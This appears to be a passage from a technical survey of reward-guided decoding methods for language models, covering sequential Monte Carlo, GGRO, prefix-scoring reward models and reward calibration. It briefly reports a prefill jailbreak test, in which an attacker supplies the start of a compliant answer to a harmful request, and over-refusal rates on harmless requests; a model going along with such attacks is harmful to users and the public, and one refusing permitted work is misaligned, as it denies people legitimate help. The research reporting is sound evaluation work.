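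Searching more widely at the start helped here too. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, reducing the number of drafts from block to block gave a win rate of 82%, compared with 78% for keeping it constant and 75% for increasing it. The ranking was the same for the other three models that Quamar and colleagues tested.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Tree search always favours the highest scores, so its output does not follow the tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical technique that Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models, also keeps several drafts but aims to sample from that distribution. In its basic form, the decoder repeats three steps:

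1. Extend each draft by one token from the base model.
2. Give each draft a weight equal to its estimated exp(λV) after the new token, divided by the estimate before it.
3. Draw a new set of drafts at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights. The same draft can be drawn more than once.

If four drafts have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the new set will on average contain two copies of the first draft, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others. Low-weight drafts tend to disappear, but each still has some chance of surviving.

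A neural network called the learned twist function estimates exp(λV). At the final token, the decoder replaces the estimate with exp(λr), where r is the reward of the finished answer. This corrects for errors in the earlier estimates, so with enough drafts the output still approaches the tilted distribution. ARGS has no such correction. If the decoder draws from the set of drafts only at the end, the intermediate estimates cancel and the method becomes soft best-of-N.

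In practice the number of drafts is limited, and poor early estimates can eliminate drafts that would have ended well. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the network with an objective meant to discourage it from ruling out promising prefixes. They also multiplied each token's base probability by the network's learned twist when choosing the next token. This is the exact next-token rule with an estimate in place of V, and it reduces the number of drafts needed.

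They found the method effective for drawing undesirable outputs from a model for safety testing, for writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and for filling in missing text. The method's weights can also be used to check the sampler. They give a lower bound on log Z(x), and an upper bound too if one exact sample from the tilted distribution is available. The distance between the bounds limits how far the sampler's output can be from its target, but it doesn't test whether the reward is right.

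*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the same scheme to reasoning. A step can be a whole sentence, and an approximate reward model replaces the optimal twist function.

### GGRO: using the reward's gradient

The methods described so far all choose among continuations that the base model proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, published in 2026, describes a decoder, GGRO, that can also insert tokens the base model would be unlikely to pick. GGRO uses the gradient of the reward model to estimate how the score would change if a different token were at a given position. One backward pass through the reward model gives these estimates for every token in the vocabulary.

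GGRO generates text normally until the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold. It then uses the gradient to select a "nudging token", inserts it, and lets the base model continue until the next uncertain position. It repeats this several times for the same segment, recomputing the gradient each time, and keeps the version with the highest reward. In a test on 100 harmful prompts with a threshold of 1.5, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text.

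The gains were largest in a safety test where an attacker supplies the beginning of a compliant answer to a harmful request and the model has to continue it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam-style questions.

| Method | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
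| Unsteered | 54.0% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 35.6% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

The gradient accounted for much of the safety gain. When the base model proposed segments without the nudging tokens, the share of successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only about one point, so most of the improvement on that benchmark came from choosing among segments. GGRO takes the top nudging token from the gradient-based distribution. Sampling the token at random from that distribution instead often produced incoherent text and cut accuracy on a science benchmark from 95% to 89%.

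GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the unsteered model. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, attacks still succeeded 59.4% of the time under GGRO, about as often as under Cascade Reward Sampling (60.5%). GGRO's speed advantage was limited to long outputs, where it used a higher entropy threshold and so intervened less often. On HH-RLHF, where answers had at most 150 tokens, GGRO took 252 minutes per 100 prompts, compared with 201 for best-of-64 and 92 for Cascade Reward Sampling.

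## Can a reward model judge an unfinished answer?

ARGS and many later decoders score unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. These scores may not be meaningful, because the value of an unfinished answer depends on how it is likely to end.

### Why a prefix can get any score

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers can give any score to a prefix. Their proof treats the score as a running total of per-token rewards. Training constrains only the final total, which many different sets of token rewards can produce.

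Suppose a four-token answer has a final score of 2. The table shows three possible running totals.

| | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Misleading | −3 | −5 | −1 | 2 |

The training loss is the same for all three, because it includes only the last column.

Rashid and colleagues use the case where every prefix scores zero to show how badly scoring prefixes can fail. Steering then leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, so the decoder would run the reward model at every position and still produce unsteered text until the last token, when almost nothing is left to choose. Misleading scores would be worse because they would steer the decoder away from an answer that would score highly once complete.

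The theorem describes what the loss allows, but real training may not produce such extreme results. A neural network uses the same weights for prefixes and complete answers, and an answer cut off after two sentences can look much like a short complete one. Some of what the reward model learns from complete answers should therefore carry over to prefixes, but how much has to be measured.

### How well early scores predict the outcome

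Quamar and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for partial answers correlated strongly with its scores for the finished answers. They tested a model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. The correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of 32 tokens to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Without ties, this would mean that the partial and final scores ranked a pair of answers the same way 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three.

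Some of this rise is unavoidable, because three blocks already make up three quarters of a full-length answer. A decoder has to rank candidates for the same prompt. If the figures pool answers to different prompts, they may overstate how well the reward model can do this, because some prompts may get low scores whatever the answer. The correlation was weakest after the first block, where AdaSearch generates the most candidates.

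A harder test is whether early scores predict which answer people choose. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut both answers in each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and checked whether the chosen answer's prefix still scored higher. It did 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% of the time after 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect judge of prefixes would score below 100% on this test, because the answer that people rejected may have had the better opening. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of people to compare the prefixes. Their choices matched people's choice between the finished answers less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. The reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length. A reward model can therefore judge the text so far reasonably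 well but still be poor at predicting how good the finished answer will be, and steering depends on that prediction.

Reward models also differ in how early they can tell two answers apart. The gap between the answers' scores grew as the answers got longer. A 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while a much smaller one needed 35 tokens for a comparable result.

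Rashid and colleagues ran a small test with 40 pairs of Reddit summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest complete. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on complete answers agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs at the three cut lengths, and on 80% of the complete pairs. With only about ten pairs at each length, these percentages are rough.

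The measurements are compatible with the theorem because arbitrary scores are possible but not inevitable. In practice, early scores contain some information, though often little in the first few dozen tokens. A reward model that is highly accurate on complete answers may still give unhelpful scores to prefixes, so developers need to test it on prefixes of the lengths it will score during decoding.

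### PARGS: training on prefixes

An obvious remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. Rashid and colleagues do this in a method called PARGS. They take a pair of answers from a preference dataset, cut both at the same length, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefixes. They repeat this for a random selection of lengths. Nobody has compared the prefixes themselves, so they label the prefix of the preferred answer as the better one.

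With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the gap between two prefix scores is the log odds that an answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. But these odds depend on how the answers in the dataset end, and the base model may finish the same prefixes differently.

PARGS decodes like ARGS, except that it normally samples the next token instead of always taking the one with the highest total. Its output does not follow the tilted distribution over complete answers, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under that distribution, the exact next-token probability is a ratio of two probabilities from the same distribution. Rashid and colleagues prove that the PARGS probability is proportional to a similar ratio, but its numerator comes from a tilted distribution over texts of length i and its denominator from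 one over texts of length i − 1. These are different RLHF solutions and need not be consistent with each other. The researchers accept this trade-off because a consistent version would require summing over every possible ending.

PARGS was tested on three main tasks. For summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), it steered a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. For dialogue, it steered Llama-2-7B with a reward model about 20 times smaller. For UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, it steered Zephyr-7B with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. A separate reward model for complete answers scored 100 outputs per task. The table includes two ways of fine-tuning the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

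| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
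| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

The figures are average rewards with standard errors.

On TL;DR, PARGS scored close to PPO and slightly above best-of-10. GPT-4 judged PARGS summaries better than ARGS summaries 73% of the time. Some of the lead over ARGS came from sampling, so greedy PARGS is the fairer comparison. It scored 2.06, against 1.57 for ARGS. Training on prefixes clearly helped in this experiment. It took about two hours on four GPUs, and using more prefixes brought no further gain.

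The results on the other two tasks, dialogue and UltraFeedback, were less encouraging. On dialogue, greedy PARGS and ARGS had the same average reward, and PARGS beat only unsteered sampling by a statistically significant margin. Best-of-10 scored about one point higher than PARGS on both tasks. It also won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. Best-of-10 scores only complete answers, so it avoids the prefix problem. In a small human evaluation on UltraFeedback, PARGS won 9 of 20 comparisons with ARGS, tied 10 and lost one.

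The researchers also tested English–German translation, using Gemma-2B as both language model and reward model. They trained the reward model on human-corrected translations, with the corrected version as the chosen answer. This data suits prefix training well because the two versions are identical up to the first correction. Greedy decoding scored 31.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. ARGS lowered the score to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2. The ranges around these scores are about ±3.5, which Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, labels as standard deviations. They are more than twice the gain from PARGS, so this result is only suggestive.

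### Controlled Decoding and the choice of endings

A prefix can have many endings, and its value depends on how much weight each one gets. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* defines a prefix's value as the average reward when the base model writes the rest, and describes two ways to learn this value.

The simpler way is to sample complete answers from the base model, score them, and train a second model to predict the final reward from every prefix. Training minimises squared error, so the second model learns to predict the average reward of answers that share a prefix. If answers with the same opening receive rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the learned value of that opening is 3.

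The other way is to train on the rule that the value of a prefix must equal the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The value of a complete answer is its reward. This training can use existing answers instead of new samples, but it needs the base model's token probabilities.

Both ways give every prefix a definite target, which removes the arbitrariness in the theorem, but they tie the value function to one base model. Rashid and colleagues argue that each new base model requires new samples and retraining. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* reports that a value function still helped with a base model it had not been trained for, so retraining may not always be necessary.

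Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to scoring an unfinished answer by the average reward of its possible completions. If opening A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and opening B always leads to 4, the best answer begins with A. But Controlled Decoding scores B higher because A's average reward is 0.

They show that PARGS can make a similar mistake. Suppose the training data contains three comparisons. In one, an answer starting with A beats an answer starting with B. In the other two, the same B answer beats weaker answers that start with A. PARGS gives each opening the result of its full answer, so A wins only one of the three comparisons and scores 0.69 lower than B, even though the best answer starts with A.

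The paper's method, FaRMA, gives each prefix the reward of its best possible ending. The steering strength determines whether this is preferable. The table applies different value functions, including the exact V from the next-token rule, to the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4.

| Value function | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding (average) | 0 | 4 |
| Exact V, λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 |
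| Exact V, λ = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| FaRMA (best ending) | 6 | 4 |

B is the better choice when steering is weak, and A is better when it is stronger. Controlled Decoding matches the exact rule at the weak extreme, and FaRMA matches it at the strong extreme. FaRMA's value doesn't depend on how likely the best ending is, so an opening with one excellent but very improbable ending would count as excellent.

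FaRMA alternates between training on complete answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and training the value of each prefix to match the highest value among all prefixes one token longer. Finding that highest value would normally require scoring every token in the vocabulary separately, but FaRMA's reward model scores all possible next tokens at once. FaRMA therefore needs one reward-model call per generated token, compared with ten for ARGS and PARGS.

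On TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, FaRMA and PPO both had an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 0.98 for unsteered text. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, FaRMA scored 1.80, PARGS 1.63 and Cascade Reward Sampling 1.92, with standard errors of almost 0.2. The gap between PARGS and ARGS on TL;DR was 0.10, much smaller than in the experiment with GPT-2 Large and well within the margin of error. The benefit of prefix training evidently varies a lot between models.

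### GenARM: rewards that add up token by token

It is also possible to keep training on complete answers and change the form of the reward model. In the method that Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, propose, the reward model is itself a language model. Its score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_r is the reward model's next-token distribution, and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Training multiplies these sums by a constant and then applies the Bradley-Terry loss.

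This form avoids the problem identified by the theorem, even though training again compares only totals, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1 at every position. Once the probability of every complete answer is fixed, there is only one way to divide it among the tokens. Xu and colleagues also prove that this form does not restrict which preferences the reward model can represent. Any reward function fits it after subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution.

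The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by π_r raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This takes one pass through each model per generated token. It is an approximation because the token scores in π_r give equal weight to every possible ending, while the exact rule weights endings by how likely the base model is to write them.

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with other methods on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. They used the same LLaMA-7B model as Khanov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge.

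| Comparison | First method wins | Tie | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65% | 8% | 26% |
| GenARM against Cascade Reward Sampling | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24% | 5% | 71% |

GenARM performed about as well as DPO, while ARGS did much worse. GenARM also beat Transfer-Q, which continues the text for 20 tokens after each candidate before scoring it, by 66% to 28%. Even with those 20 tokens, the reward model is still scoring an unfinished answer, and producing them made generation about 18 times slower than with GenARM.

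In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steered Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the largest, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between the unsteered model and a DPO-trained version. It also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes. ARGS did poorly on long answers and often produced gibberish, as one would expect if its scores for prefixes were unreliable. GenARM's win over best-of-16 contrasts with the PARGS results on dialogue and UltraFeedback. PARGS used much smaller reward models there, which may explain part of the difference.

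### SP-PRM: checking the inherited labels

PARGS labels the opening of the chosen answer as better than the opening of the rejected one, even when it is worse. Xie and colleagues found that such labels can be harmful and designed a training method, SP-PRM, to filter them out.

They start from a property they call score consistency. If one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other answer's prefix of the same length. They prove that a greedy decoder can then find the highest-scoring answer. In practice, reward models can only approach this property. For example, if the best and worst answers start with the same words, that opening would have to score at least as high as every other opening of the same length, because it begins the best answer, and no higher than any of them, because it begins the worst. All openings of that length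 would therefore have to tie.

SP-PRM cuts each pair of answers at random lengths, about five times on average. A second reward model, trained on complete answers, scores the shortened pairs. SP-PRM discards a shortened pair if these scores contradict the label inherited from the full pair, and gives more weight to pairs with a larger score gap. A gap of 3 points counts about 3.5 times as much as a gap of 0.5.

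Training improved consistency modestly, with the chosen answer's prefix scoring higher about 65% of the time at 50 tokens, up from 60%. The filter mattered more for text quality. In a dialogue test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARGS won or tied 56% of comparisons with the unsteered model when using the original reward model, and 57% when using SP-PRM. With prefix training but no filter, the figure fell to 46%, and some answers became repetitive, including a scrambled egg recipe that ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The unfiltered version has essentially the same training objective as PARGS, so this result is a reason not to rely on inherited labels alone.

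Xie and colleagues also tested SP-PRM on grade-school mathematics problems. Process reward models for mathematics can be overconfident. They often learn from correctness labels for individual steps, but SP-PRM again learned from pairs of complete solutions cut short. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original reward model and with SP-PRM. Chunk-level beam search is a tree search that adds 30 tokens at a time.

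| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, original | Llama-3.2-1B, SP-PRM | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

Without steering, the models got 54.0% and 61.5% right. ARGS with the original reward model therefore made both models worse, and SP-PRM only brought them back to slightly below their unsteered accuracy. Scoring longer chunks worked better, and scoring complete solutions worked best. SP-PRM also improved best-of-16, which never scores a prefix, by two points, so at least part of the benefit must come from something other than better scores for unfinished text, such as the additional training.

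## In what ways can a reward be miscalibrated, and which methods does each way harm?

A reward is miscalibrated when its scores do not match the true quality of the answers. Invalid scores for prefixes are one source of mismatch, but a reward model that sees only complete answers can also go wrong, in four ways:

- Wrong order: a worse answer scores higher than a better one.
- Wrong scale: the order is right, but the gaps between scores are too large or too small.
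- Shifting zero point: the same score means a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.
- Wrong probability: the score is supposed to be the chance of success, but answers succeed more or less often than it predicts.

The harm depends on how the decoder uses the score. Suppose the base model writes answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their correct scores are 0, 1 and 2. The table changes these scores in different ways. The tilted distribution uses λ = 1, and the last column lists the answers that a decoder with a fixed threshold of 1.5 would accept.

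| Change | Scores of A, B, C | Best-of-4 returns C | Tilted distribution returns C | Accepted at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 80% | 67% | C |
| Add 5 to every score | 5, 6, 7 | 80% | 67% | A, B, C |
| Double every score | 0, 2, 4 | 80% | 87% | B, C |
| Raise only the top score | 0, 1, 4 | 80% | 94% | C |
| Swap the bottom two | 1, 0, 2 | 80% | 67% | C |
| Swap the top two | 0, 2, 1 | 19% | 24% | B |

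Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation can't change its choice. In tilting, adding a constant c to every score multiplies every weight by exp(λc), which cancels when the decoder divides by the total, but stretching the scores changes the result. A fixed threshold uses the score itself, so even adding a constant can change what passes.

### Wrong order

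Errors in how a reward model ranks answers harm every method, and errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. With N = 16, 81% of the answers best-of-N selects come from the tenth of the base model's answers that the reward model ranks highest. With N = 64, 99.9% do, so the order of the rest hardly matters.

An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this kind of error. For example, a reward model that reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, but makes no other mistakes, would still order 99% of random pairs correctly, because only 1% of pairs consist of two answers from the top tenth. The average true percentile of the chosen answer would fall from 80 to 79.8 with best-of-4, but from 98.5 to 91.5 with best-of-64.

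Adjusting a reward model's scores with an increasing function cannot fix how it ranks answers. As Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, the adjustment does not change the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. A reward model can therefore rank answers well but give very bad probabilities, and the reverse also happens. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found both cases among process reward models for mathematics. ReasonEval's probabilities were fairly well calibrated before any adjustment, yet choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions often gave lower accuracy than taking a single solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was good at picking out correct solutions despite its poorly calibrated probabilities.

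### Wrong scale

Errors in the reward's scale affect soft best-of-N, ARGS, sequential Monte Carlo and every other method that weighs the reward against the base model's probabilities. They also affect stopping rules that compare the expected gain in score with a fixed penalty per sample.

If all scores are too large by the same factor, the user can divide λ by that factor. An uneven distortion is harder to correct. In the table, raising only the top score increases C's share from 67% to 94%, and no single λ would restore the original probabilities of all three answers.

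The distortion can also differ between prompts. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (*InfAlign*, 2025) sampled 100 answers to each of ten prompts about helpfulness and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship varied considerably between prompts, so a λ that works well for one prompt may steer the model too strongly or hardly at all on another.

Even a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model may have the wrong scale for steering, because the gap between two scores measures how many people agree on the better answer, not how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer a version with a typo corrected, the gap is 4.6. A major improvement that only 60% of people recognise gets a gap of 0.4. The tilted distribution would therefore favour the typo correction far more strongly than the major improvement.

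### A different zero point for each prompt

Pairwise training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) handles this by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero. A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt would need a separate constraint for every prompt, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set only one zero point for the whole dataset.

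A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels in best-of-N and in tilting, which compare answers to the same prompt, but not in Cascade Reward Sampling, which compares each segment with a target score, or in rejection sampling, which needs a maximum score. If a prompt's scores are all two points too low, the decoder may repeatedly reject good text. If they are two points too high, it may accept the first thing the base model writes.

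Comparing answers to different prompts could help link the prompts' zero points. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. It also shows that, under simple assumptions about the scores, two answers' scores differ more on average when the answers are to different prompts, which makes annotators' choices more reliable.

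An arbitrary zero point also makes it risky to turn a single score into a probability. σ(r) is the chance that people prefer an answer to one with a score of zero, which may differ from the chance that the answer is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its σ(r) predicted a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%.

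### Measuring errors in probabilities

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual success rates, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities are from this ideal. It sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each bin. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

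The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both measures, but they can disagree. The table shows four ways of scoring ten answers, of which five are correct.

| Prediction | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.40 | 0.41 |
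| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 for correct answers, 0.2 for wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

Predicting 0.5 every time gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't help choose an answer. The third row has a higher calibration error even though it separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. A low calibration error is therefore not enough to show that a reward model can steer a language model.

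### Process reward models overestimate success

The success probability of an unfinished solution is the chance that the language model will reach the correct final answer from there. To estimate this, Park and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to each problem, then continue eight times from each step of each solution, and measured how often the continuations ended correctly. They compared these success rates with the predictions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored best among small open models on a benchmark for process reward models.

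The table shows the model's calibration error before and after correction. MATH500 contains competition-style problems similar to those used for the correction. AIME is a harder mathematics contest whose problems were not used. The two R1 models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
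| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | below 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Overestimates made up 71–92% of the squared error on MATH500 and more than 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weaker language models and for harder, less familiar problems. The pattern for difficulty is clear in five of the six models, and the one for weaker models holds on MATH500. On AIME, however, the two R1 models had the largest errors, possibly because their solutions look convincing even when wrong.

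A process reward model scores a partial solution without information about which language model will finish it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the error into two parts: the reward model's error in predicting how often the model that generated its training data would succeed, and the difference between that model's success rate and that of the model being steered. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.85 for a partial solution from which the first model would succeed 80% of the time and the steered model only 30%. Of the total error of 0.55, 0.05 comes from the reward model and 0.50 from the difference between the two language models. In the paper's experiments with visual mathematics problems, the success of a weak 2-billion-parameter model was overestimated, as expected, and the overestimates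 were larger on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Correcting the overestimates with quantile regression

Park and colleagues corrected the process reward model by training it further on sampled success rates for 500 problems. They changed its output from one number to the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The true probability should be above the 10% quantile in nine cases out of ten, so this quantile is a cautious estimate.

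The training loss weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 10% quantile, predicting 0.1 too high adds 0.09 to the loss, while predicting 0.1 too low adds only 0.01. The model therefore learns to keep this estimate low unless the evidence for success is strong.

Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply the same curve to every score. They worked for some weak models on MATH500 but did poorly on AIME. Quantile regression also uses the text of the problem and the solution, so it can correct two equal scores by different amounts. Its nearly perfect result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is weak evidence for the method, because that model solved only 0.4% of the problems per attempt and a constant prediction near zero would also have done well.

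### What overestimates do to a sampling budget

Overestimates do the most harm when the decoder uses the predicted probability to decide how many answers to generate. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct is 1 − (1−p)^n. To make this chance at least C, the decoder needs

n = log(1−C) / log(1−p)

answers, rounded up. For C = 0.95 and a predicted p of 0.5, the formula gives 5 answers. If the true p is only 0.1, the decoder needs 29. With 5 answers, at least one is correct only 41% of the time. Even then, the reward model still has to pick out the correct one.

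Park and colleagues tested this with a target of C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 answers. They set the budget from the process reward model's prediction before the language model wrote any of the solution. For the corrected version, they used the cautious 10% quantile. In both cases, they used the original scores to choose the final answer. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of answers in brackets.

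| Model and test | Single answer | Best-of-64 | Budget from original scores | Budget from corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 23% | 48% | 23% (1) | 46% (41) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 80% | 85% | 80% (1) | 84% (15) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14% | 27% | 14% (1) | 18% (62) |

With the original scores, the decoder nearly always stopped after one answer, which means the predicted chance of success was almost always at least 99%. The same scores worked well for choosing among 64 answers. Correcting them saved a lot of computation on MATH500 and slightly reduced accuracy, but saved at most 9% of computation on AIME. The AIME accuracy figures are rough because there were only 60 problems.

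### Replacing scores with quantiles

Balashankar and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense. Their method replaces an answer's score with its quantile among the base model's answers to the same prompt. If an answer scores higher than 92 of 100 sampled answers, its calibrated reward is 0.92. Each sampled answer with the same score counts as half.

This gives every prompt the same scale and zero point. If the base model's answers never tie, the same λ produces the same amount of steering for every prompt. With λ = 5, for example, the expected rank of the answer is 81% and the KL divergence is 0.65, close to the values for best-of-4.

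Quantiles do not correct errors in how the reward model ranks answers, and they do not measure the probability of success. If the base model gets a problem wrong every time, its highest-scoring answer will still have a calibrated reward near 1. Quantiles also discard the size of the gaps between rewards. A prompt whose answers are almost equally good gets the same range of rewards as one with excellent and terrible answers, so the decoder may steer strongly for little benefit.

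Estimating the quantiles takes many samples. With 100 samples, all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability, and getting within 0.05 would take about 740 samples. Balashankar and colleagues generate the samples in advance for a fixed set of training prompts. For a new prompt, a decoder would have to generate them at decoding time, which would take about as much compute as best-of-100.

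They also tested whether calibration makes a reward model less dependent on a misleading phrase. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to those in the harmlessness data. In the test set, they added the phrases to the rejected answers instead. The calibrated reward models chose the right answer more often than the uncalibrated ones.

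Replacing scores with quantiles preserves the order of the answers to a prompt, so it cannot by itself change which answer a reward model prefers. The improvement probably comes from how the researchers trained the calibrated models. The test is therefore weak evidence that converting an existing reward model's scores to quantiles would help a decoder.

Balashankar and colleagues mainly report results for a separate training method, which transforms the calibrated rewards and then fine-tunes the language model to do well when users later apply best-of-N. Their reported win-rate gains of 3–8% come from this fine-tuning, so they do not apply to a frozen model.

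### Predicting how reliable a score is

A single probability doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If 12 of 16 sampled continuations succeed, the estimated success rate is 75%, but another 16 might easily give about 60% or 90%. Several methods published in 2026 therefore predict a range of plausible success rates.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called BetaPRM to predict the success probability and how certain that prediction is. The model learns from the number of successful continuations, such as 12 out of 16, and does not treat 75% as the exact probability. For a predicted probability of 0.75, the standard deviation might be 0.04 for a familiar kind of step and 0.22 for an unfamiliar one.

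The decoder can then mark down solutions with many uncertain steps. Compared with an ordinary process reward model, this raised best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points across four visual mathematics benchmarks, depending on the scorer's underlying model. In a second experiment, the decoder stopped early if the leading solution was clearly ahead even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it rewrote another promising solution from a doubtful step. This used 17–34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and slightly raised accuracy on all four benchmarks.

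Quantile regression learns each quantile separately, so the predicted 60% quantile can end up below the 50% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) proposes learning all the quantiles together as one curve that can only rise. This method reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression.

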